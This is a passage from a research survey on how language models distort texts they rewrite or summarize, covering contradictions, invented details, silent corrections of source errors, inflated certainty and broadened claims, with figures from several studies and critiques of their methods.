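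Detection worked fairly well with the stronger models. When ChatGPT checked its own descriptions, 84% of the pairs it flagged were real contradictions, and it found 83% of all the contradictions. Vicuna-13B found only 25% of them.

The researchers then had ChatGPT remove the conflicting details, which eliminated 76% to 90% of the contradictions, depending on which model had written the text. ChatGPT changed the sentence about Freeman to state that he was born in the United States. Removing the date makes sense if nobody knows which one is right. In rewriting, the source usually shows which detail is right, so deleting it would only replace a contradiction with an omission.

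### Contradictions in long documents

More recent studies look for conflicts between parts of the same text. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. An LLM judge, o4-mini, then extracted passages that might conflict, compared them in pairs, and quoted the evidence for each error. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Errors per 10,000 words | Average length in words | Errors per story |
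|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 9,050 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.31 | 5,584 | 0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.52 | 8,929 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o | 0.71 | 1,241 | 0.09 |
| MiniMax-M1-80k | 3.45 | 1,442 | 0.38 |

GPT-5 and GPT-4o made the same number of errors per story, but GPT-5's stories were about seven times as long. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may have lower error rates.

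When the researchers planted 1,000 errors in 200 stories, the judge found 55% of them, and 88% of the errors it reported were real. Two professional novelists found 17%. If the judge performed equally well on the main test, the true rates would be about 1.6 times those in the table. But the planted stories had five errors each, far more than the stories in the main test, so false alarms may make up a larger share of the errors in the table.

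The judge also counted some things that aren't contradictions, such as shifts in style and abandoned plot lines. In one example, a student known for being extremely shy stands up and praises herself to the whole class. Both statements can be true, and the story says her classmates were surprised. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't distinguish errors from deliberate surprises.

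The number of errors in a story grew roughly in proportion to its length, but *ConWriter* (2026) found that some models made fewer errors per word in stories four times as long.

The conflicting passages were often far apart. The average gap between a fact and its contradiction was 31% of the story's length for geography and 30% for dates and times. In a 9,000-word story, that is about 2,700 words, so a checker that compares only neighbouring sentences would miss most of these contradictions. For changes of narrative perspective, the average gap was only about 5%.

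*ReportLogic* (2026) found that models often generate figures in reports that look reasonable individually but are inconsistent with each other. For example, a report might divide a population into three classes that make up 40%, 35% and 30% of it, which adds up to 105%.

Reports can also contradict their sources. *Wiki Live Challenge* (2026) tested research agents, which search for sources and write long articles from them. The share of their statements that contradicted the cited references ranged from 2.9% for a system using GPT-4.1 to 6.9% for one using Qwen-3-max. These agents had to find and combine several sources, which is harder than rewriting one.

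Rewriting part of a long document can cause both errors at once. If a model changes a price in one paragraph and leaves the old price in another, the new version contradicts the source and itself. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) created similar conflicts on purpose to test whether automatic reviewers would mention them. They used a language model to alter passages in 257 research papers, producing 1,164 versions with one contradiction each.

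Their best system, which used Claude Sonnet 4 to read each paper in three passes, caught over 70% of the contradictions in main claims. A contradiction counted as caught if any of four reviews mentioned it. The detection rate generally fell for details further from the main claims. Since the system's task was to write a review, it may have left out some minor conflicts that it could have found if asked.

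Real errors were harder to detect. In papers that their authors had withdrawn, the same system identified the stated error in 16% of cases, or 26% counting similar criticisms. Many of these papers were in mathematics and physics, while the system was designed for machine learning. The planted contradictions may also have been easier to notice, because human raters found that 34% of a sample didn't fit smoothly with the surrounding sentences.

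## Invented content

A useful count of invented content has to separate the additions a task allows from the ones it doesn't. A paraphrase shouldn't add anything, so any content the source doesn't support can be counted as a hallucination, even if it is true. For other tasks, this definition would count parts of many good rewrites as errors. A positive reframe has to add a viewpoint, and a simplified medical leaflet may need to explain what "hypertension" means.

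### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations

Maynez and colleagues distinguished intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent information in the source, from extrinsic ones, which add information that a reader could not infer from it. One of their models changed the name of Zac Goldsmith, a candidate for mayor of London, to "Nigel Goldsmith". This is extrinsic because no Nigel appears in the source article. Another model called him a "former London mayoral candidate", which is intrinsic because it combines terms from the article into a claim that the article doesn't make.

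Later papers often use a different definition. *Challenges in Domain-Specific Abstractive Summarization and How to Overcome them* (2023) defines an intrinsic hallucination as one that contradicts the source and an extrinsic hallucination as one that cannot be verified from it. If a document mentions an earthquake in 2020, changing the year to 2015 is an intrinsic hallucination, and adding a sentence about a flood is an extrinsic one. Intrinsic hallucinations in this sense are the same as premise contradictions, while under the original definition the two only overlap, because the article about Goldsmith doesn't rule out that he had run for mayor before.

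*Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (Gogoulou, Zahra and colleagues, 2025) uses a third definition, in which a rewrite is an intrinsic hallucination if the source does not entail it. For the source "it is cold and wet", both "it is not cold and wet" and "it is cold and windy" are hallucinations, but "it is cold" is not. Because the definitions differ, figures for intrinsic hallucinations from different papers may measure different things.

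Maynez and colleagues had three annotators check one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. The table shows how many summaries contained at least one word that all three marked.

| Writer | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four models | 17–20% | 63–72% | 73–79% |
| BBC journalists | 7% | 73% | 77% |

The journalists added unsupported material about as often as the models did. Their summaries were the articles' introductions, which often included facts that the rest of the article didn't repeat. The models had trained on about 204,000 articles paired with these summaries, so they had learned from examples with added material. Few of the models' additions were correct because the models, unlike the journalists, mostly didn't know the facts.

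### When an addition is allowed

Ziems and colleagues write that positive reframing requires "the introduction of new content and new perspectives" as well as meaning preservation. They don't define which new content is acceptable. A reasonable rule would allow an addition that meets four conditions:

- The request calls for that kind of addition.
- The addition responds to something in the source.
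- It doesn't report a new fact about the people or events in the source.
- Any general fact it contains is true.

The third condition is hard to apply to reframes, because a new viewpoint is a claim about the writer's state of mind. One test is whether the writer could make the addition true by agreeing with it. "I'm determined to learn better time management" passes because the writer can decide to be determined after reading it, while a claim that the writer slept well last night fails.

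The study's example of a hallucination is a reframe that mentions a good night's sleep, although the original post was about nosebleeds in the bath. The paper doesn't quote the reframe. If the reframe says the writer slept well, it reports a new fact and fails the third condition. If it says the writer is looking forward to a good night's sleep, it passes the third condition but fails the second, unless the post also mentioned being tired.

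The phrase may be common in the human rewrites that the model learned from. Another model in the study, trained on the same rewrites, produced "it is a good night's sleep" for a tweet about having too much to think about.

The table applies the rule to other additions. The hypertension example is invented, and the rest come from the study.

| Source | Addition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm such a lazy procrastinator" | "I'm determined to learn better time management" | Allowed |
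| A complaint about sitting in the car until a caravan is ready | "the kids" are in the car | Not allowed |
| A complaint about doing well in some classes and badly in others | "I'm doing better than I was at the age of 11" | Not allowed |
| "This math class is impossible to pass" | "I know I can pass it" | Doubtful |
| A leaflet about hypertension | "Hypertension means high blood pressure" | Allowed in a simplification, but not in a copyedit |

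The maths example is doubtful because the writer can decide to keep trying, but she can't simply decide to be certain.

The caravan example casts doubt on the study's 2% hallucination rate. The rewrite mentions children and the original tweet doesn't, yet the paper presents the rewrite as a success. The rewrite came from the same BART model whose errors the researchers counted. If they overlooked similar invented details in the 100 outputs, the true rate was higher.

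The rule protects readers better than it protects the writer's voice, because a writer who checks a reframe can delete a hope she doesn't share, but a reader who sees only the reframe will assume the writer holds that hope.

### Additions that are true

An addition can be true and still mislead. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) suggests that correct additions could improve summaries. This makes sense for news, where readers want to understand the event, but less sense for a witness statement. If the witness said only that a car drove past, and a model adds the car's colour from another document, readers will think the witness saw the colour.

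*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) uses the term "genuine hallucination" only for a claim that no credible source can verify. The researchers checked summaries against the source alone, and separately with outside knowledge included. Including outside knowledge made the most difference for science news, where the prompt invited models to explain technical terms. Human summaries of science news scored below the average of five models when checked against the source alone, but recovered when outside knowledge counted too. On the other four datasets, the prompts forbade added information, and human summaries did not fall below the average even when checked against the source alone.

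The paper's explanation is that people more often add context on purpose, while models more often make things up. That is a good reason to check the additions in a science article against outside sources. The check is less useful for a personal text, because no public source records details such as whether a stranger slept well. A true but unrelated addition would also pass the check.

Current models sometimes add arguments as well as facts. In an example from *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026), the original text claimed that models trained on a certain dataset learn to hallucinate from its faulty summaries. GPT-6 Astra's rewrite says that such training "may encourage unsupported generation", and adds that the inconsistencies in the summaries alone don't prove that the training causes it. This caveat is a sensible criticism of the argument, but it came from GPT-6 Astra, and readers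 would attribute it to the original paper.

### Corrections of the source's mistakes

Models also replace false statements in a source with true ones. *Harmful Factuality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, Findings of the EACL conference) looked for these corrections, while most earlier work looked for false statements in rewrites of true sources.

In one example, a teacher asks a model to summarize a student's essay, which describes Confucius as a US philosopher of the Civil War period. The summary describes him as a Chinese philosopher of the Spring and Autumn period. That is correct, but it isn't what the essay says, so the teacher never finds out about the student's mistake.

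To measure this behaviour, the researchers took 1,000 Wikipedia texts and replaced names and other entities, such as places and periods, in two ways:

- **Soft replacement:** software adds random noise to the embedding of the original name, then picks the word in a model's vocabulary whose embedding is closest to the result. "Einstein" might become "Bohr".
- **Hard replacement:** GPT-4o chooses a different name of the same type and similar length, such as "Isaac Newton" for "Albert Einstein".

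For the soft method, if v is the embedding of the original name, the replacement is the word w that maximizes

cos(v + αδ, Embed(w))

where δ is random noise and α controls its strength, usually 0.1.

Models then summarized each text, or rephrased it after being told to preserve its meaning. Software counted a correction if the output contained the original name but not the replacement. The table shows the results for rephrasing. The figures in brackets, recalculated from the paper's data, exclude names that the output didn't mention in either form.

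| Model | Corrected after soft replacement | Corrected after hard replacement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.5% (20%) | 2.3% (4%) |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.4% (9%) | 2.8% (5%) |
| o4-mini | 5.0% (8%) | 3.1% (5%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.4% (4%) | 1.5% (3%) |
| o1 | 0.5% (1%) | 0.7% (2%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.4% (14%) | 2.2% (5%) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.2% (3%) | 1.4% (3%) |

The hard replacements are probably a better guide to ordinary mistakes. The soft method can turn a name of several words into a single word, which may look like a typing error that a model ought to fix. Even the results for hard replacements may not apply to private documents, because a model can only correct facts it has learned, and Wikipedia covers subjects that models have learned well.

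Li and colleagues conclude that larger models correct more. The Llama models fit this pattern, as do GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. But o4-mini, which OpenAI sells as a small model, corrected more than o1 did, so something other than size must also matter. In summaries with soft replacements, the rates were 7.7% for o4-mini and 3.9% for o1.

They also report that models are much more likely to correct names near the start of a text. In its summaries, GPT-4o corrected 11.8% of the names in the first quarter of the text and 1.0% of those in the last. Much of the difference arises because the summaries left out 95% of the names in the last quarter. GPT-4o corrected 41% of the names it mentioned from the first quarter and 21% of those from the last. When it rephrased the texts, position made almost no difference by this measure, with rates of 22% at the start, 24% in the middle and 21% at the end.

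In Li and colleagues' tests with soft replacements, a short instruction to use only the knowledge in the text reduced the correction rate in GPT-4.1's summaries from over 5% to under 2.5%.

*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) tests how models turn structured data into sentences. Its more detailed instruction tells the model to treat every supplied fact as authoritative, and not to correct it, hedge or add a disclaimer. Under a matching rule, the LLM judge gives full marks to an impossible period such as "from 2000 to 1900" if the data contains it. These rules would suit an archivist copying old records, but someone rewriting a dosage leaflet would want the model to point out a suspicious number.

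### Detecting unsupported content

Gogoulou and colleagues tested hallucination detection with HalluciGen, a task in which a model is given a source text and two rewrites and has to pick the rewrite that contains a hallucination. The test has 119 paraphrase examples in English and 119 in Swedish, plus 100 translation examples in each direction for English-French and English-German. People wrote many of the hallucinations by changing a number, name, date, tense or other detail in a good rewrite.

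The researchers compared open language models from four families with a small NLI classifier. The table shows some of the F1 scores, which combine precision and recall (1 is perfect). Each language model's score is an average over six English prompts.

| Task | NLI classifier | Llama-3-70B | Mixtral-8x7B | Llama-3-8B | EuroLLM-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English paraphrase | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
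| Swedish paraphrase | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| English to French | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| French to English | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| English to German | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| German to English | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.26 |

The classifier beat every language model's average score on paraphrases, but a language model did better on three of the four translation tasks. The fourth family, GPT-SW3, was tested only on paraphrases and did poorly, averaging at most 0.47 in English.

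Some models were very sensitive to the prompt. On English paraphrases, Llama-3-8B scored 0.35 when asked which rewrite was a "hallucination" without a definition. It scored 0.87 when asked which rewrite supported the source, and the researchers counted the one it didn't pick as the hallucination. Larger models didn't always do better. Mixtral-8x22B averaged 0.63 on English paraphrases, below the smaller Mixtral's 0.81, partly because it often gave invalid answers, such as choosing both rewrites.

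Detecting errors in practice is harder than this test, because a user normally has only one rewrite and doesn't know whether it contains an error. The test also counts every unsupported addition as an error, so a detector built this way would flag the hopeful part of a good positive reframe.

### Rates in recent benchmarks

Vectara, which sells tools for detecting and correcting hallucinations, publishes a widely used leaderboard that ranks models by how often they hallucinate in summaries. A new version launched in November 2025 with over 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, on subjects including law, medicine and finance. The prompt tells models to use only the passage and not to infer anything. Vectara's own detector, HHEM, scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a summary that scores below 0.5 counts as hallucinated.

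In Vectara's launch results, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro's was 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-4 were above 10%. These models are now about a year old. Refusals don't count as hallucinations, so Vectara also reports how many articles each model summarized.

Measured rates of invented content depend heavily on the detector. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports that trained detectors such as HHEM perform poorly on a difficult set of human-labelled summaries. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), which describes Vectara's own work, reports that LLM judges do too. FaithJudge is meant to improve on both by showing an LLM judge several labelled summaries of the same article before it assesses a new one. Its verdicts agree better with human labels, but it needs labelled summaries for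 every article, so it can't check a user's own document.

A rate per summary also differs from a rate per claim. *PRISM* (2026) has an LLM judge divide the number of hallucinated claims in a summary by the total number of claims. A summary with one unsupported claim out of five scores 20%, whereas on Vectara's leaderboard the whole summary either passes or fails. If 1% of claims were unsupported and every summary made 20 independent claims, about 18% of summaries (1 − 0.99²⁰) would contain at least one unsupported claim. Long articles can lead to longer summaries with more claims, which may partly explain why Vectara found higher rates for long articles.

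*PRISM* tells the judge to check simplifications for "new or unsupported factual claims". A correct definition of a technical term is a new factual claim, so a simplification could score worse for explaining the term than for leaving it unexplained.

In *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026), models turned accounts in patients' own voices into shorter texts resembling clinical case descriptions. For two styles of account, 34% of the rewrites gave an age that the patient hadn't stated, with a median error of eight years. Rewrites also added a vital sign, laboratory value or dose that wasn't in the account in 29% of cases for one of these styles, 19% for the other and 8% for a third style.

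Some rewrites also added stock phrases such as "no known drug allergies", which could be dangerous if a doctor relied on them. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) points out that a plausible clinical statement isn't necessarily accurate. About 12% of the invented values matched the exam question the account was based on, so the models had sometimes recalled the textbook case.

Despite these inventions, the models' average accuracy rose by 2.2 percentage points when they rewrote the accounts first, excluding one model that couldn't follow the rewriting instructions. A hospital that measured only the accuracy of the final answers might conclude that the rewrites were safe to put in patients' records.

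### Why models add details instead of leaving them out

Kalai and colleagues, who proved the lower bound on error rates, also blame the way tests score answers. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being correct earns p points on average, so guessing is never worse than admitting ignorance. If a wrong answer instead cost k points, guessing would pay only when

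p − k(1 − p) > 0, or p > k/(1 + k)

If the penalty for a wrong answer is one point, a model should guess only when its confidence is above 50%. A three-point penalty raises that threshold to 75%.

This explanation fits factual questions better than it fits rewriting. If the source text doesn't give a patient's age, a model rewriting it can leave the age out instead of guessing or saying that the age is unknown. Vectara's leaderboard rewards this omission because it penalizes unsupported claims and gives no credit for extra detail.

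Imitation may be a better explanation for some additions. Case descriptions usually begin with the patient's age, so a model trained on many of them is likely to add an age even when the source doesn't give it. Models trained on the BBC summaries similarly learned to add facts that weren't in the article. If imitation is the main cause, changing how tests score guesses will do little to prevent these additions, and better training examples would help more.

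Imitation of the training examples can't explain all invented content. Two of the models that Maynez and colleagues tested had learned from the same BBC pairs, and differed mainly in that one had first trained on a large amount of other text. That one wrote faithful summaries 26.9% of the time, compared with 20.7% for the other.

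## Changes of certainty, stance and emphasis

In a radiology report, a doctor describes extra empty space behind a patient's breastbone and gives chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) as one possible explanation. A language model paraphrases the sentence and attributes the space to COPD. A check for the four errors from the 2022 study would probably miss this change. The paraphrase changes the wording, doesn't contradict itself and names no disease that the report leaves out, and it doesn't contradict the report because the patient may have COPD. But someone who read only the paraphrase might start treating a disease that nobody has diagnosed.

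A strict entailment test would catch the lost hedge, but a checker that looks for new names, numbers or events would miss it, because the rewrite makes the same claim about the same patient and changes only how sure the author sounds.

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the source of the example, calls such a change certainty distortion. It is the most detailed study on the subject, although its headline rates depend heavily on how small a change counts as distortion.

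### Measuring a change of certainty

Let c(x) be the certainty that a text x expresses, from 0 to 1. For a source xₒ and a model's rewrite xₘ, the difference is

δ = c(xₘ) − c(xₒ)

A positive δ means the rewrite sounds surer than the source, and a negative δ means less sure. The certainty distortion rate is the share of rewrites for which δ isn't zero. If the judge sees any difference in certainty between "may" and "might", changing one to the other therefore counts as much as changing "may" to "definitely does".

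Scoring each text separately worked badly. When Belem and colleagues strengthened some sentences on purpose, existing classifiers' scores barely rose, because the originals had already scored near the maximum. One classifier gave 0.997 to a sentence in which findings "suggested" something and 0.999 to a version in which they "strongly support" it.

The researchers instead had GPT-5.4-mini compare the source and the rewrite directly, without telling it which was which. It rated one text as clearly or slightly more certain, or found no clear difference. Because LLM judges can favour a text for its position, the researchers ran each pair in both orders and counted it as a tie if the two verdicts picked different texts as more certain.

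Five models each paraphrased 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of which a classifier had rated as uncertain. The models also rewrote the findings in the style of a New York Times journalist and simplified the X-ray sentences for patients. The table shows how often the certainty changed.

| Model | Science: paraphrase | Science: news | X-ray: paraphrase | X-ray: simplified | Average |
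|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% | 37.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% | 43.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% | 49.4% |

The figures are highest for news, but those changes are also the hardest to call errors. The prompt asked the model to write like a journalist, which changes the genre, and didn't ask it to keep the author's caution. Claude turned "these studies provide evidence that" into "scientists have discovered that", which is how many newspapers would put it. The paraphrase figures are better evidence of unwanted changes.

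Even the paraphrase figures for science and medicine aren't directly comparable, because the prompts differed. Belem and colleagues suggest that models distort science more because they have seen similar general claims in training, whereas a particular patient's X-ray is new to them. But the scientific prompt included an instruction to "avoid copying phrases from the provided text", which gives a model less freedom to keep the source's hedges, and the X-ray prompt didn't. The difference in prompts can't be the whole explanation, because whole X-ray reports also had lower distortion rates than whole abstracts, even though models were told not to copy phrases from those reports.

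### More certain or less certain

Most models raised certainty more often than they lowered it. On the scientific tasks, Claude, Gemini and Qwen raised it 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, while GPT-5.4-nano and Llama did both roughly equally often. On the X-ray tasks, every model except Llama raised certainty 1.5 to 3 times as often as it lowered it. Llama lowered it more often.

If most of the sources were hedged, models would naturally raise certainty somewhat more often than they lowered it, because a hedged sentence has more room to gain certainty. To test this, the researchers ranked the sources by certainty and compared equal-sized groups of the most and least certain. Four of the five models raised the certainty of 50% to 75% of the least certain scientific findings, but lowered the certainty of only 20% to 50% of the most certain ones.

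Claude and Gemini also strengthened about 20% of findings that were already confident. One source reads "We show that this single meal had an overall and long-lasting impact." Gemini's paraphrase begins "Our analysis proves". The paraphrase is stronger even though it removes no hedge, because scientists use "prove" much more sparingly than "show".

Shortening explains some of the increase in certainty, since hedges take up words and are easy to cut. But among news rewrites within one word of the source's length, about 45% to 55% of the outputs from several models still sounded more certain.

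Another possible cause is that models strengthen claims they agree with. This is plausible because Zahraei and colleagues found that models often alter claims that conflict with their training. But when Belem and colleagues asked models about the scientific claims, the answers had almost no relationship with the changes in certainty (a rank correlation of about −0.1). Belem and colleagues also consider writing conventions and preference training as possible causes. Earlier research on question answering found a bias against expressions of uncertainty in human preference data, but nobody has shown that this bias causes the changes in rewriting.

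### How much of the effect is noise

The best check on the judge is a set of pairs in which both texts are equally certain. Belem and colleagues made such pairs by lightly editing scientific findings, then tested 100 of them with an earlier version of the judge's prompt. The judge wrongly rated the rewrite as more certain in nine pairs and less certain in four, and gave inconsistent answers for another 25.

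With only 100 pairs, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 21%. GPT-5.4-nano's rate of 12.5% for simplified X-ray sentences is therefore no higher than the noise might be. For the larger figures, a rough correction is possible. If the judge catches every real change and wrongly flags a share f of unchanged pairs, an observed rate r corresponds to a true rate of

(r − f) / (1 − f)

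With f = 0.13, the averages of 30% to 49% fall to about 20% to 42%. This correction assumes that the final judge raises false alarms as often as the earlier version. It might raise more, because it could also choose "slightly" and compared freely reworded texts, or fewer, because its prompt included a worked example of two texts with no clear difference.

The noise may also be biased upwards. This isn't established, because a split at least as uneven as nine to four would happen by chance about 27% of the time. But this imbalance is about as large as the one the study reports for most models, and ruling out an upward bias would require a bigger set of unchanged pairs.

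Some individual verdicts are doubtful. In one report, fluid around the heart "would be difficult to exclude". In the rewrite, it was difficult to determine whether there was any fluid. This sounds just as uncertain, but the judge gave it the highest score for added certainty. The judge rated a similar rewording of a sentence about the lungs as slightly less certain than the original.

Human judgements offer only limited support. The 129 people who compared 240 pairs agreed weakly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The judge's ratings correlated better with the average human rating than a typical person's did (0.47 against 0.34), so it is a reasonable substitute for one more annotator. But the disagreement among people shows that many of the differences are too small to judge clearly.

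Counting only the pairs that the judge called clearly different lowers the rates in news rewriting from 44–75% to 4.3–15.6%. Four of the five models still raised certainty 1.4 to 1.8 times as often as they lowered it. The lower range is probably more useful to someone deciding whether to trust a model with a news summary. A radiologist may care about the small changes too, because "likely" and "possible" can lead to different follow-up tests.

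One of the classifiers that rate texts separately partly supports the judge's results. It found changes in certainty in 25% to 36% of scientific paraphrases and 6% to 13% of X-ray paraphrases. These rates may be too low, since the classifier is poor at detecting added certainty. Its results for Llama also differed from the judge's, with certainty raised in 11.8% of X-ray paraphrases and lowered in only 1.2%.

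The LLM judge also found changes of certainty in 23.9% of news sentences that humans had written about the same scientific findings, about half the rate for the best model. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the journalists weren't following the models' instructions and may have known more about each study. Still, it suggests that the models changed certainty more often than science journalists usually do.

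### Larger models, less randomness and better prompts

Larger models did better in some families. In news rewriting, the rate fell from 74.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 55.7% for Claude Opus 4.7, but GPT-5.4, at 46.1%, was slightly worse than its smallest version. On X-ray paraphrases, size made no consistent difference. Newer models have since replaced these, and the study can't show whether they do better.

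Distortion rose by 9% to 20% when the models always chose the most probable next token (greedy decoding) rather than choosing with some randomness, and most of the extra changes increased certainty. This suggests that more certain wording is often the most probable, and that randomness sometimes keeps a hedge that greedy decoding would remove.

Changing the prompt helped more. Belem and colleagues added three short instructions in turn, asking the model to preserve the meaning, not to hallucinate and to preserve the degree of certainty. With all three, the average rate fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for scientific paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news.

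The instruction about certainty also brought increases and decreases roughly into balance. But a model can overstate one finding and understate the next, so the average can show little change in certainty even when both rewrites are wrong.

The problem also appeared in longer texts. When the models paraphrased or summarized 500 abstracts from 2020, the judge found a change in 15% to 25% of the claims it could match, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. For X-ray reports, only 2% to 5% of sentences changed. Nobody has compared this version of the judge with human ratings, so the results for longer texts are less secure than those for single sentences.

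### Five paraphrases in a row

Small changes matter more if they build up. Belem and colleagues had each model repeatedly paraphrase its own output to produce five versions, and compared each with the original.

In the science text, nearly all the change in certainty came with the first paraphrase, but in the X-ray sentences, increases in certainty kept accumulating over repeated paraphrases. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the X-ray sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Decreases in certainty stayed roughly flat for every model.

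One sentence began as "There could be tiny pleural effusions", meaning small amounts of fluid around the lungs. In a later version the effusions "may be present", and eventually they "are present". Each change looks minor, so a person who compared each version only with the one before it might approve them all.

The X-ray sentences contained about three times as many hedges and similar words as the scientific findings (4.84 per 100 words against 1.54), so more of these words could still be lost after the first paraphrase. Judge noise is a less likely explanation here than for the single rewrites, because the noise would have to grow with each version, mostly in one direction.

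### Broader claims in scientific summaries

A summary can keep every "may" and still claim too much by applying a result to more people than the study did. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three changes:

- **From specific groups to whole categories:** a result about the patients in a trial becomes a result about patients in general.
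- **From past to present tense:** "did not result in" becomes "does not increase".
- **From description to advice:** evidence that supports a diet becomes a statement that doctors should consider it.

In one example, the original reported that weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The summary by Llama 3.3 70B described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group. The summary omitted the dose, the comparison and the time limit, and added a general claim of safety.

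The table shows results for 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which already drew at least one broad conclusion by these criteria. The figures show how many more of the summaries did so, as a percentage of the 100.

| Model | Plain request | "Step by step" | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69% | 56% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45% | 55% | 60% |
| DeepSeek | 26% | 48% | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11% | 19% | 4% |

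Asking for accuracy made three of the four models worse. The prompt instructed them not to introduce any inaccuracies but didn't explain that a broader conclusion would count as one. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy might have made it more likely, just as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one, but they didn't test this. A simpler possibility is that the instruction led the models to write in a more authoritative style. The instruction in Belem and colleagues' study named the property to preserve, which may be why it worked better.

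The two studies also found opposite effects of temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are. In the earlier study, setting it to 0 instead of 0.7 reduced the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%. In the later study, a temperature of 0 increased certainty distortion. The models, tasks and measures all differed, so lowering the temperature can't be a general remedy.

The researchers also compared the models' summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries that experts had written for NEJM Journal Watch, a publication for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models' summaries. When an outcome is common, an odds ratio is larger than the ratio of the percentages. If 40% of the human summaries had contained a broad conclusion, for example, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 76% of the models' summaries did. The experts were also writing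 for other experts, and a university press office might have been less careful.

Some of the changes are harmless. A study found that caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" of one type of extra heartbeat. One summary switched to the present tense, saying that coffee "does not significantly increase" them. A reader who asks for the main point probably wants to know what coffee does, and the summary still introduced the result with "suggest". The change of tense matters more when the study was small or its participants were unusual. The researchers didn't judge whether the evidence justified the broader conclusions, so their rates measure departures from the source, not false medical claims.

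A summary can also overstate a paper's findings because the abstract overstates them. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that in some fields, a language model usually interpreted a paper's main result as stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion. The study used one model and a few journals from a single publisher. When a model has access only to the abstract, even a perfectly faithful summary would repeat any overstatement in it.

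Checks for faithfulness have begun to cover certainty. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) gives an LLM judge six questions about certainty, including whether a summary drops words like "may" or "suggests", whether it presents a preliminary finding as established fact, and whether it still credits claims to the right people or studies. Four of the six cover only claims that have become too strong, so a summary that made a well-supported result sound doubtful could pass most of them.

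### Stance and emphasis in essays

The position a text argues for can change even if its facts stay the same. Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write without a language model and allowed the other 55 to use GPT-4o-mini as they liked. An LLM judge then labelled each essay as for, against or neutral.

The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users of the model than among people without it. This is a relative increase, so a share of 30% would become about 51%. Heavy users also felt that their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but both groups were about equally satisfied with their essays.

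The experiment doesn't show that heavy use caused the neutrality. Access to the model was random, but participants chose how much to use it, and 28 of the 55 with access used it lightly or not at all. People with no strong view about money may have been more willing to let a model write the essay. Comparing all 55 with the 45 who had no access would avoid this problem. If those 28 wrote neutral essays as often as the people without access, the increase across all 55 would be only about 34%.

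The researchers conclude that the heavy users' essays fail to convey their real opinions. But before the task, the researchers did not ask participants what they thought about money and happiness, so there is no earlier opinion to compare with the essay. Many of these essays also had no human draft, which makes them weak evidence about rewriting.

The second experiment, which is closer to the subject, used 86 student essays about self-driving cars written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised their essay after an expert commented on it. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the first drafts and the comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and compared the models' revisions with the students' own. All three were small or fast models, and larger ones might have followed the instructions better.

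The five instructions were for a general revision, a "minimal" edit, a grammar edit, an expansion of the ideas, and a completion in which the model treated the draft as a first paragraph. The last two require new content, so large changes there are unsurprising. The "minimal" and grammar edits should have changed little.

To measure changes in vocabulary, the researchers used the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the word frequencies of the draft and the revision. If P and Q are the two sets of frequencies and M is their average, it is

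½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

This score is 0 if both texts use the same words equally often and 1 if they share no words. The students' own revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. The models' revisions averaged 0.57 to 0.62 with the "minimal" instruction and the expert's comments. They also used 31% to 56% fewer pronouns, which fits a shift from personal experience to impersonal argument.

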